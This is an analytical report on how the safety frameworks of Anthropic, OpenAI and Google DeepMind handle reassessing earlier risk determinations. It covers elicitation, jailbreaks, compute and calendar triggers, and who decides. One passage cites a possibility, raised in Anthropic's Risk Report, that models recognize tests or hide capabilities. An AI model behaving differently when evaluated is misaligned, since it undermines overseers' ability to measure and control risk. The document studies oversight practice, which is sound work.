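# Reassessment triggers in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: wording and practice, 2023 to 2026

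## What a reassessment trigger is and what it reopens

A reassessment trigger is a clause in an AI developer's safety framework that names an event, a date or a finding after which the developer must, or may, reopen a judgment it has already made about a model. A safety framework is a company's published policy for severe risks from its AI, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale hacking. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Three of these companies make the strongest public models. Their current frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

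### The two determinations

In a safety framework, a company writes down in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections a model with those abilities would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic's original policy paired each capability level with required mitigations and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

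For each model, the developer records two decisions: whether the model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold (the capability determination) and whether the protections around it reduce the risk enough (the safeguard determination).

OpenAI most clearly separates the decision about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold from the decision about whether its safeguards are sufficient. A model crosses the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Before release, staff run automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed it,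 staff also prepare a Safeguards Report, which explains how the harm could occur, which safeguards protect against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The capability decision draws on both test scores and what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

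A public capability determination can be as short as one sentence. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, that its model Astra met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, the level above "High". It had previously said only that Astra might meet that threshold.

Google also works in two steps, first assessing capabilities and then judging "residual risk", the risk that remains once protections are in place. For models at its higher thresholds, it adds a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable in a given deployment. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google deems its risk acceptable without a residual risk judgment or a safety case. Wrongly concluding that a model has not reached a threshold is therefore the more worrying error, because nobody then has to ask whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic has combined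 the two questions since February 2026. In its first Risk Report, it considered its models' capabilities and its protective measures together when assessing catastrophic risk, so readers have to find the separate determinations within a longer argument.

### Why a determination goes stale

Both determinations are made on a particular date, and a model can become more dangerous after that date even if its weights (the numbers that training produces) don't change.

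The main reason to reassess a model is that earlier tests may have understated what it can do. Test results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. METR explains that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), better prompts, access to tools such as code execution, and "scaffolding" (software that lets a model work through many steps) can all substantially raise performance after the original training. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A finding that a model falls below a threshold therefore means that the company's testers could not get it to reach the threshold with the methods they had at the time.

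A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to provide help its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works across most requests. A new jailbreak can cast doubt on the safeguard determination alone or on the capability determination as well, depending on how the company tested capability. OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If the testers managed that, a jailbreak discovered later reveals little about capability, because they had already seen what the model does when it doesn't refuse, but it still counts against the safeguard determination. If they tested only the version that refuses, the same jailbreak puts both determinations in doubt.

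People also keep trying to get around safeguards after a model is released. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* mention that between April 20 and September 11, 2026, the company ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, on its biological-weapons classifiers (filters for dangerous exchanges). An attack that succeeds months after release provides evidence that nobody had when the model was released.

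What happens in actual use can also trigger a reassessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from the Preparedness Framework, lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. Such evidence can arrive before any public release, since companies use new models internally first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own monitoring.

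Outsiders can also reach a different answer from the same facts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, drew on a private version of the company's August report and other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". A reviewer can therefore dispute a capability determination and still accept the overall verdict on risk. More evidence of this sort is likely, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced, the same month, outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce who work inside the company.

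Some of the doubts are known from the start. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes. If either is true, the determinations based on those tests would need to be reconsidered.

New evidence can also point toward less caution. Google takes into account what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. An earlier safeguard determination can therefore become outdated because it is now stricter than the company's own standard requires.

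### The six parts of a trigger

It helps to take a trigger clause apart. The following clause is invented for the purpose and comes from no company's framework:

> If the Safety Officer finds that an incident, an outside evaluation or our own monitoring gives significant reason to doubt a determination about a deployed model, we will repeat that determination within 30 days and publish the result.

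| Part | Words in the invented clause |
|---|---|
| Event | "an incident, an outside evaluation or our own monitoring" |
| Test the event must pass | "significant reason to doubt" |
| Decider | "the Safety Officer" |
| Required action | "we will repeat that determination" |
| Deadline | "within 30 days" |
| Publication | "publish the result" |

Even this clause, which has all six parts, leaves the company a lot of discretion. The 30 days start when the Safety Officer makes a finding, and nothing requires the officer to make one.

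Actual trigger clauses tend to be incomplete. OpenAI commits that if it finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. This clause includes an event, a test and a required action, but no deadline or commitment to publish. It names no decision-maker other than "we", although elsewhere the framework assigns judgments about safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also has a "fast track" for risks that develop rapidly, but it doesn't specify a number of days for that either.

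Whether a reassessment is due usually depends on a single adjective. Google's framework calls for a new critical capability assessment of a later version of an existing model only if two conditions hold. The version must have meaningful new capabilities or "material" increases in performance, and Google must believe the increase could "materially undermine" the case for accepting the risk. Neither condition includes a number, so an outsider who thinks a change was material cannot show that Google was bound to agree.

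The companies differ in how clearly they identify who decides. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google assigns the review to "the appropriate governance function" without specifying which one. All of these people work for the company or sit on its board.

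How much a trigger requires depends mostly on the verb. Google's risk assessments, safety cases and mitigations "may be updated" as a result of monitoring after release, which permits a reassessment but does not require one. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about a whole framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. "Will" is stronger, but the action that follows it also matters, since a company that promises only to review its safeguards can do so without changing them.

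Anthropic has a deadline similar to the one in the invented clause. It commits to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analyzed. Here too the period starts only when the company makes its own determination, so a slow determination does not breach the rule.

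### Four kinds of trigger

Triggers also differ in what sets them off: the calendar, training compute, a change to the model, or field evidence (anything learned about a model after its determination).

A calendar trigger starts a reassessment on a schedule, so nobody has to notice anything first. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its deployed models every three to six months. Microsoft, in the excerpts that METR collected, commits to a preliminary assessment at least every six months, and the Korean company Naver aims for quarterly evaluations. However, a problem that surfaces a week after one review may wait months for the next.

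Compute triggers require a reassessment when a developer has put a set amount of additional computation into training. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a fuller assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last model to have undergone one. Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms. This threshold is exact, but it doesn't account for what people learn to do with a finished model, so Anthropic added a second condition of six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements. It used calendar time because it had no better way to measure those improvements. OpenAI has since observed that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which makes compute an even weaker guide.

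A model-change trigger depends on something the developer does. OpenAI's examples include letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights, and adding significant features, if the change leaves an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". An update that brings an unexpectedly large jump in capability also counts. A company will almost certainly know that it has released a model's weights, but it may not see how much the release matters.

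Only field-evidence triggers directly address the possibility that the original determination was wrong, or has become wrong while the model stayed the same. They are also the hardest to write, because nobody can list every future incident in advance, so drafters use words like "reasonable" and "material". Someone, usually an employee of the company that made the determination, then has to notice the evidence, pass it on and concede that it meets the test. Legal duties now add some outside pressure.

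Reassessing a model is different from revising the framework itself, because new rules can change what happens to every future model without reopening the determination on any existing one. A sample framework that METR (2025) placed in the public domain usefully has separate headings for "Model report updates" and "Framework assessment triggers". OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

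### Three outcomes, and what stays out of sight

When new evidence arrives about a model that already has a determination, the company's response can take three forms.

In a formal reassessment, the developer says publicly that new evidence led it to reopen a named determination under its framework, and gives the result, even if the finding is unchanged. In forward application, the developer uses the evidence to change how it assesses or protects later models but leaves the earlier determination unchanged. In informal resolution, the developer responds with account bans, patches, a rollback or a blog post, and mentions no determination under its framework.

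Suppose a university team shows that a released model, connected to a new tool, can complete a hacking task it failed in the company's own tests. If the company announces that it has revisited its finding that the model is below the cybersecurity threshold, and reports its conclusion, that is a formal reassessment. Adding the tool to the tests for its next model would be forward application. Blocking the tool and thanking the team would be informal resolution. The company might well do two of these, months apart.

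An outside body's disagreement with a company, such as METR's with Anthropic, is field evidence, and it becomes part of a formal reassessment only if the company takes it up. A scheduled report that covers an old model again counts as a reassessment only if the company ties its new judgment to new evidence.

The labels record whether the framework played any visible part in the response. They don't measure how good the response was, since a ban within the hour may protect more people than a formal reassessment three months later.

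Outsiders cannot distinguish an unpublished reassessment from an informal resolution or from no action at all. The companies have plenty of room to withhold this information. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", with redactions where necessary, and documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions for internal use. Google aims to inform government authorities, but not the public, if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports and discloses the existence of each redaction, though a redaction may cover the most important evidence. A count of formal reassessments is therefore a minimum, and the undercount is probably larger for the companies that promise to publish less.

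## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from fixed testing intervals to periodic Risk Reports

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) between September 2023 and July 2026. The early versions required Anthropic to retest a model after a set period or a large increase in training, and to follow a fixed list of steps if the results were bad. Since February 2026, the policy has instead required periodic Risk Reports, which are published and cover all deployed models, and Anthropic's leadership decides how to respond to them.

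| Version | In force from | What changed for reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Evaluations every three months |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Full assessment after four times the effective compute or six months of better elicitation; Capability and Safeguards Reports |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | A promise to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever Anthropic moves to stronger safeguards |
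| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Nothing; the update narrowed the security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months; two off-cycle triggers |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Nothing in the triggers; a clearer definition of the automated AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New wording for the off-cycle triggers |
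| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | A coverage date up to 30 days before a Risk Report appears |

### Three days late

The first version of the policy sorted models and their protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered tiers in which a more dangerous model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic allowed three months between rounds of evaluations. It also wanted a buffer between current models and the dangerous level, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, so that a model could improve somewhat between tests without reaching that level.

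Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy, and the entry for October 15, 2024 includes a review of Anthropic's own compliance. The company's most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month interval ended. Anthropic explained that the extra time let its teams improve their elicitation and so run better tests. It then clarified how to measure the interval, which had been ambiguous, and doubled it to six months because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

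A three-day delay makes no real difference to anyone's safety, and the argument for a longer interval is reasonable, since a rushed test that understates a model's abilities may be worse than a late one. But Anthropic had a breach to admit because it had committed to a specific interval, so anyone with the dates could check whether the test was late. Few clauses in the current policy make a breach that easy to identify.

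More seriously, Anthropic admitted in the same entry that some of the evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The omission cast some doubt on the finding that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic judged it unlikely that the evaluations had substantially understated the model's capabilities, and began tracking such gaps to avoid them in later evaluations. It did not announce a repeat of the old tests, so the change applied only to future ones.

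Anthropic listed two further shortfalls. It had replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tests with ones it thought better, without first amending the policy, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It concluded that none of the four shortfalls posed more than minimal risk, and that it needed to track its compliance better and make the policy more flexible.

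### Version 2: what happened when a model failed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to use this testing schedule. In the preliminary assessment, the first of two stages, staff checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have undergone a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if it had four times the effective compute or if six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment when neither condition held.

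Anthropic said it would run preliminary assessments on "both new and existing models, as needed". The six-month condition could therefore apply to an unchanged model only because testers had become better at eliciting its capabilities. The wording "as needed" left Anthropic to choose which existing models to assess.

The comprehensive assessment put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to map the likely ways of causing harm, test the model on them, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get dangerous help from it. Testers had to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, so they used versions of the model without safety training. They also had to forecast informally whether better elicitation would raise the scores before the next round of testing. Anthropic hoped to complete the assessment and make the decision within about a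 month.

If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. New evidence could therefore trigger this requirement by undermining the argument that the model was safe, even if it didn't prove that the model was dangerous.

Staff wrote up the findings in a Capability Report. If the model needed the stricter ASL-3 protections, they also wrote a Safeguards Report on whether those protections worked. ASL-3 was the tier for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic first activated it in May 2025.

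The ASL-3 deployment standard also covered the period after release. Anthropic had to "prespecify empirical evidence" that would show the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and set up a process for reviewing performance "on a reasonable cadence", for example by monitoring the responses to jailbreak bounties and analyzing past usage. Anthropic also had to show that it could find and fix jailbreaks fast enough to keep them from meaningfully helping an attacker. After approving the safeguards, leadership had to revisit and reapprove them at least once a year.

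Of all the provisions in the nine versions, the monitoring requirement looks most like a trigger based on field evidence. A company that has described normal operation in advance will find it harder to explain away a departure from it. However, Anthropic committed to a review process but not to reopening the Safeguards Report if the evidence fell outside the normal range, and it put no figures in the policy itself.

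The policy was much more specific about a model that turned out to need ASL-3 protections the company couldn't supply at once:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures offering the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses or handing a subject over to a weaker model.
2. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. Where the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
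3. Anthropic would not train a model of equal or greater capability until it had met the ASL-3 security standard.

These steps applied "in any scenario" where Anthropic determined that a model required the protections, so they covered models customers were already using. Anthropic expected to rarely need the harsher steps. It also promised to prepare and rehearse procedures for severe jailbreaks of deployed models, including restricting access in an emergency.

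In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act.

### Version 3: a report instead of a test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the compute multiple and testing interval with a promise of a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must set out the evidence on what the models can do, the protections in place and how well they work, the remaining risk for each kind of threat, and an overall assessment. Anthropic must also explain whether, and why, it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

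The report covers every publicly deployed model, however old, and some models that only Anthropic's own staff use. This helps anyone who wants to see determinations revisited. Under version 2.2, Anthropic published summaries of its assessments when it deployed a model, but it could have kept a later retest private. Now even an old model that nobody has complained about comes up for public assessment at least twice a year, though Anthropic may discuss similar models as a group.

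Anthropic has kept to the schedule so far. It published the first Risk Report with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates the August report to August 14, ten days before the six-month deadline. The August report was 186 pages long and disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

Version 3.0 required each Risk Report to cover the public models as they stood on publication day. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, lets the company choose a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic can still include newer information but doesn't guarantee that it will be complete. The company reasonably wanted to avoid rewriting a long document at short notice to cover last-minute developments, but the change means new evidence can go unaddressed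 for longer. If evidence against a model arrives the day after a coverage date, Anthropic can publish that report a month later without it and the next one six months after that, so nearly seven months can pass before the company has to address the evidence in a Risk Report.

Each report must also look back. Anthropic has to discuss:

- noteworthy cases where its protective measures changed or departed, even temporarily, from what the previous report described, and what this meant for the overall risk
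- decisions since the last report to start using a high-risk model internally, and whether they still appear reasonable given any "noteworthy new information"
- changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding safety goals, and any goals it missed

Only the item on internal use requires Anthropic to reassess an earlier decision in light of new information, and it doesn't cover the decision to release a model to the public. The item on protective measures covers departures from the measures as described, so it doesn't apply if a filter runs exactly as described and someone finds a way around it. That bypass would be covered only by the general duty to discuss how effective the protections are.

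Even so, the scheduled review has already led to a formal reassessment. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report and downgraded its own February judgment of the risk.

### The two off-cycle triggers

Anthropic also has to publish something between Risk Reports when it releases a much stronger model or finds that it is using a much riskier one internally. It reworded both triggers in May 2026.

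| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | A model that Anthropic judges "significantly more capable" than every model in its latest Risk Report | A model that is "significantly more capable" than "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks" from biological and chemical weapons, misalignment or automated research |
| Internal use | A model that "could pose significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models" | A model whose risks from misalignment or automated research "significantly exceed those of all models for which we have publicly analyzed such risks" |
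| What Anthropic must publish | A discussion of how the model's capabilities and propensities "affect or change" the analysis in the Risk Report | "An analysis of an individual model's relevant risks" |
| Deadline | On release, with no number of days; for internal use, 30 days after Anthropic's determination | The same |

The policy now compares a new model with those whose risks Anthropic has analyzed publicly, rather than only with those in its last Risk Report. Suppose Anthropic had published a Risk Report in February, released a far stronger model in March and then released a slightly stronger one in April. Under version 3.0, each new model would need a discussion because both would be well ahead of anything in the February report. Under the current wording, the April model needs none if Anthropic analyzed the March model's risks in its system card, the document that accompanies a release.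 This saves some repetition, but a series of small unanalyzed steps would still require a new analysis once they added up to a significant advance over the last publicly analyzed model.

In version 3.0, the internal trigger covered risks from all of the policy's thresholds, including chemical and biological weapons. It now covers only misalignment and automated research, probably because a model used only by Anthropic's staff is unlikely to help a stranger build a weapon. The contractor episode calls for some caution about that assumption, since people outside the company's regular staff held a great many conversations with the filters off.

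Version 3.0 also required Anthropic to explain how a new model changed the Risk Report's analysis. The current text lists the effect on "prior analyses" only as one example of what to cover.

### Evidence about a model already released

Neither off-cycle trigger applies when someone learns something new about a model that is already public. The release trigger applies "when we publicly deploy a model". If a model turns out in the fourth month after release to be much more capable than its tests showed, Anthropic isn't deploying a model at that point, so the trigger doesn't apply.

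The internal trigger is more promising because its 30-day clock starts with a determination rather than a launch. If Anthropic has used an unreleased model for months and then discovers that it is significantly riskier than anything analyzed in public, the clock starts at that point. This makes it a proper field-evidence trigger, but only for models used inside the company. It normally can't cover a released model that Anthropic's staff also use, because the model must be significantly riskier than all models whose risks the company has already analyzed, and a released model will normally be one of them.

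A few other clauses come close to requiring reassessment outside the regular schedule. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for biological and chemical weapons, including bug bounties and threat intelligence to keep assessing the danger from jailbreaks, but it will publish updates on these in its periodic Risk Reports. It must keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or report the deviations, "generally via subsequent Risk Reports". It must also promptly investigate staff reports of noncompliance and notify the board if one is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. That clause could lead to quick action, but it responds to broken rules, and a model can become more dangerous without anyone breaking a rule.

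The current policy therefore does not oblige Anthropic to reopen a judgment about a released model before the next Risk Report when new evidence appears. Version 2.2 had no automatic trigger of this kind either, but it expressly empowered an officer to order a full assessment and listed the steps to take if the model failed. Version 3 dropped both provisions, along with the advance description of normal operation and the yearly re-approval of safeguards. In exchange, it guarantees that the question will come up publicly within months. An outside observer is probably better off under version 3 in an ordinary half-year but worse off in an emergency, when the response depends on what Anthropic chooses to do.

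### Who decides

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk assessment and on any deployment or development plans that depend on it. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. Version 2.2 also gave the two officials the final say, but required them, "before moving forward", to share a decision to deploy and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Under version 3, they share their decisions "promptly" after approving a Risk Report.

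A Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Trust only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger given what other companies' models already do. The extra approval makes sense, since any company can use this argument to excuse almost anything as long as a rival is behaving worse. But the policy doesn't say who judges whether the argument played a major role, and the people best placed to know are those who would otherwise approve the report alone.

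Internal criticism has become slightly less formal. Version 3.0 provided for "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each report. In the current text, Anthropic says only that it will "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". Before version 3.4, it had to show the fully unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Now it has to show that report to at least 200 employees, and everyone with regular clearance still gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material as reasons for the change. The company counts on these readers to object if it withholds too much from the public version.

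The policy requires outside review only when Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the automated AI research threshold and the public report is "significantly redacted", meaning that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge the conclusions from it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted.

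The Trust gained a broader power in version 3.2, which requires Anthropic to conduct an external review of all or part of a Risk Report whenever the Trust requests one. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers, where version 3.0 provided only for consultation, and receives regular briefings on training, capability tests and safeguards. If troubling evidence about a released model emerged in April, the Trust could have February's report reviewed externally without waiting for August's. No other provision lets anyone outside Anthropic's management force a review between reports. However, the review can be private, the reviewers can comment and recommend but can't block anything, and the Trust has to hear about the evidence and decide to ask.

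### The argument over flexibility

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement of version 3.0. The first, which bears directly on reassessment, was that the company had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous. It noted that more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends.

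Anthropic's other reasons were political and practical. Governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and the policy's higher tiers might demand protections no company could build alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The company could have made the higher tiers easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

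Another reason, according to GovAI, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive against honestly declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold, since doing so could have forced very costly protections or even a pause. Anthropic would have had the same incentive not to reopen an old determination.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected mainly that nothing in the new policy prevents Anthropic from releasing a finished model. The old policy named required protections, whereas the new one asks for a "strong argument" that risk is contained, and Anthropic judges its own arguments. Anthropic commits to delaying a model that lacks such an argument only when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Mowshowitz added that three to six months between Risk Reports is a long time when new models come out every two months, but granted that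 the reports are more likely to be candid if they cannot block a release.

GovAI's view was negative at first but became more positive. It thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. It was less troubled by this than some others were because it had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and because the old footnote made the commitment conditional. It preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and it valued the coverage of internal models. Its main remaining complaint was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses its own redactions. It suggested requiring board approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain capability level.

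Much of this depends on whether severe consequences make a company more careful or less forthcoming. The August report is the first real evidence, and it favors Anthropic's side on candor. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on that report, thezvi (2026) withdrew the earlier skepticism, writing that Anthropic had disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to. The praise was conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

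But August was a fairly easy test. Anthropic could admit a lapse and downgrade an earlier conclusion while still describing the overall risk as low, so it faced some embarrassment but didn't have to withdraw a product. It would be harder to report that a model already earning money is too dangerous to leave on the market. In that case, version 2.2 required Anthropic to fix the protections or withdraw the model. Under version 3.4, the company would have to acknowledge the risk in its next report and explain why the benefits justified it. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

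## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: changes that void an earlier report

OpenAI has no fixed schedule for reassessing released models, although Anthropic now does. It mostly reassesses a model when it changes the model, or how people can use it, so much that the earlier report no longer applies. OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, a beta in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. It dropped the beta's monthly reporting cycle and compute threshold in version 2.

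### The beta: tests "as often as needed"

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff scored each model from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each area had one score for the model without protections and another with them. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with protections.

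OpenAI promised to run its tests before, during and after training, "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", and to repeat them whenever there was "a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". As written, this rule was stricter than the one in Anthropic's version 2, which set the threshold at a fourfold increase.

The beta also allowed evidence from actual use to change a model's score. The Preparedness team kept the scores on a Scorecard, which it was to update for "observed misuse" among other things, and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. If a model reached "high", OpenAI would "not continue with deployment" until protections brought the score back to "medium". Read literally, that covers a model already on sale, so misuse that raised its score to "high" could have forced OpenAI to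 fix or withdraw it.

OpenAI included a worked example in which better elicitation overturns an earlier expectation. The Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting and now forecasts that a model still in training will reach "critical" for cybersecurity within six months. The team asks for an urgent review, the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive agree with the forecast, and development of that model stops until there are enough protections. The example doesn't mention the models OpenAI had already released, which the new technique would presumably make more dangerous too.

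AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, accuses OpenAI of ignoring the beta's promises of independent audits of the Scorecard tests and of tests on versions of a model fine-tuned for misuse.

### What version 2 covers

| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tests | "As often as needed", with a monthly report | Before each covered deployment |
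| Compute or method | Doubling of effective compute, or a "major algorithmic breakthrough" | No trigger |
| Changes to an existing model | No separate clause | A change that leaves an old report "no longer reasonably applicable" |
| Evidence from use | Observed misuse feeds into the Scorecard | Evidence that safeguards are "not working as expected" leads to a review |
| Emergencies | The Preparedness team can request a fast track | "We" can request a fast track |

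In version 2, OpenAI replaced the Scorecard with the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report. It kept only the "High" and "Critical" levels and reduced the areas that can trigger safeguards to three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also reworded some thresholds. For example, one way to reach Critical in cybersecurity had been to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which probably no system could do. In version 2, doing this in "many hardened real-world critical systems" is enough.

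The framework now applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release outside the company
- any agent, including one that only staff use, that can do substantially more than the best existing systems
- an existing model, if OpenAI changes how it is deployed so much that either of its reports is "no longer reasonably applicable"
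- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

Every covered model needs a Capabilities Report, and one that crosses a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report. OpenAI promises to start work on the safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding that it has.

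OpenAI can reuse safeguards from one deployment to the next, and it expects most deployments to need few new ones. If it misjudged a set of safeguards the first time, every later model that relies on them has the same weakness. Version 2 of the framework doesn't say that reassessing the safeguards for one model means reassessing them for the others.

### When an old report no longer applies

OpenAI's three examples of a change in deployment are fine-tuning by customers, a release of the weights and a major new feature. Each could void a report. Customers who fine-tune a model may train away its refusals. Once the weights are public, OpenAI can't monitor conversations or ban accounts, so a Safeguards Report that relied on either describes protections that no longer exist. A new feature, such as a tool, may let a model carry out tasks it could previously only describe.

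When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. The group can't assess a change it doesn't know about, and version 2 doesn't require product teams to report changes to it.

The rule for incremental updates is more awkward, because an update counts if it brings an "unexpectedly" significant increase in capability, and the obvious way to discover such an increase is to run the tests that the rule is supposed to trigger. OpenAI adds in a footnote that if a model was below High, versions that the company distills, fine-tunes or quantizes (compresses by storing its numbers less precisely) will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This seems reasonable for compressed copies, which are usually weaker than the original, but less obviously so for fine-tuning,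 which can make a model much better at one narrow task. OpenAI treats fine-tuning by customers as a possible reason to discard a report, but ordinarily applies the old result to models it fine-tunes itself.

All of these triggers start with something OpenAI does. If outside researchers built better scaffolding six months after release, and the model then completed attacks it had failed in OpenAI's tests, the case wouldn't match any of the four examples, because the model, its features and the conditions of its deployment would be unchanged. OpenAI says that it watches for better elicitation techniques and will "reassess our evaluations as needed". That is a promise to improve the tests, and OpenAI could keep it by using the improved tests only on its next model.

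AI Lab Watch criticized version 2 for a related reason. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but the purpose of testing is to establish an upper bound. A company can set an upper bound by adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much better the model would do with better elicitation. Version 2 has no such buffer. If a model scores just below a threshold, a modest improvement in prompting is therefore enough to make OpenAI's determination wrong, and no clause clearly requires OpenAI to reassess the model.

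### New evidence about safeguards

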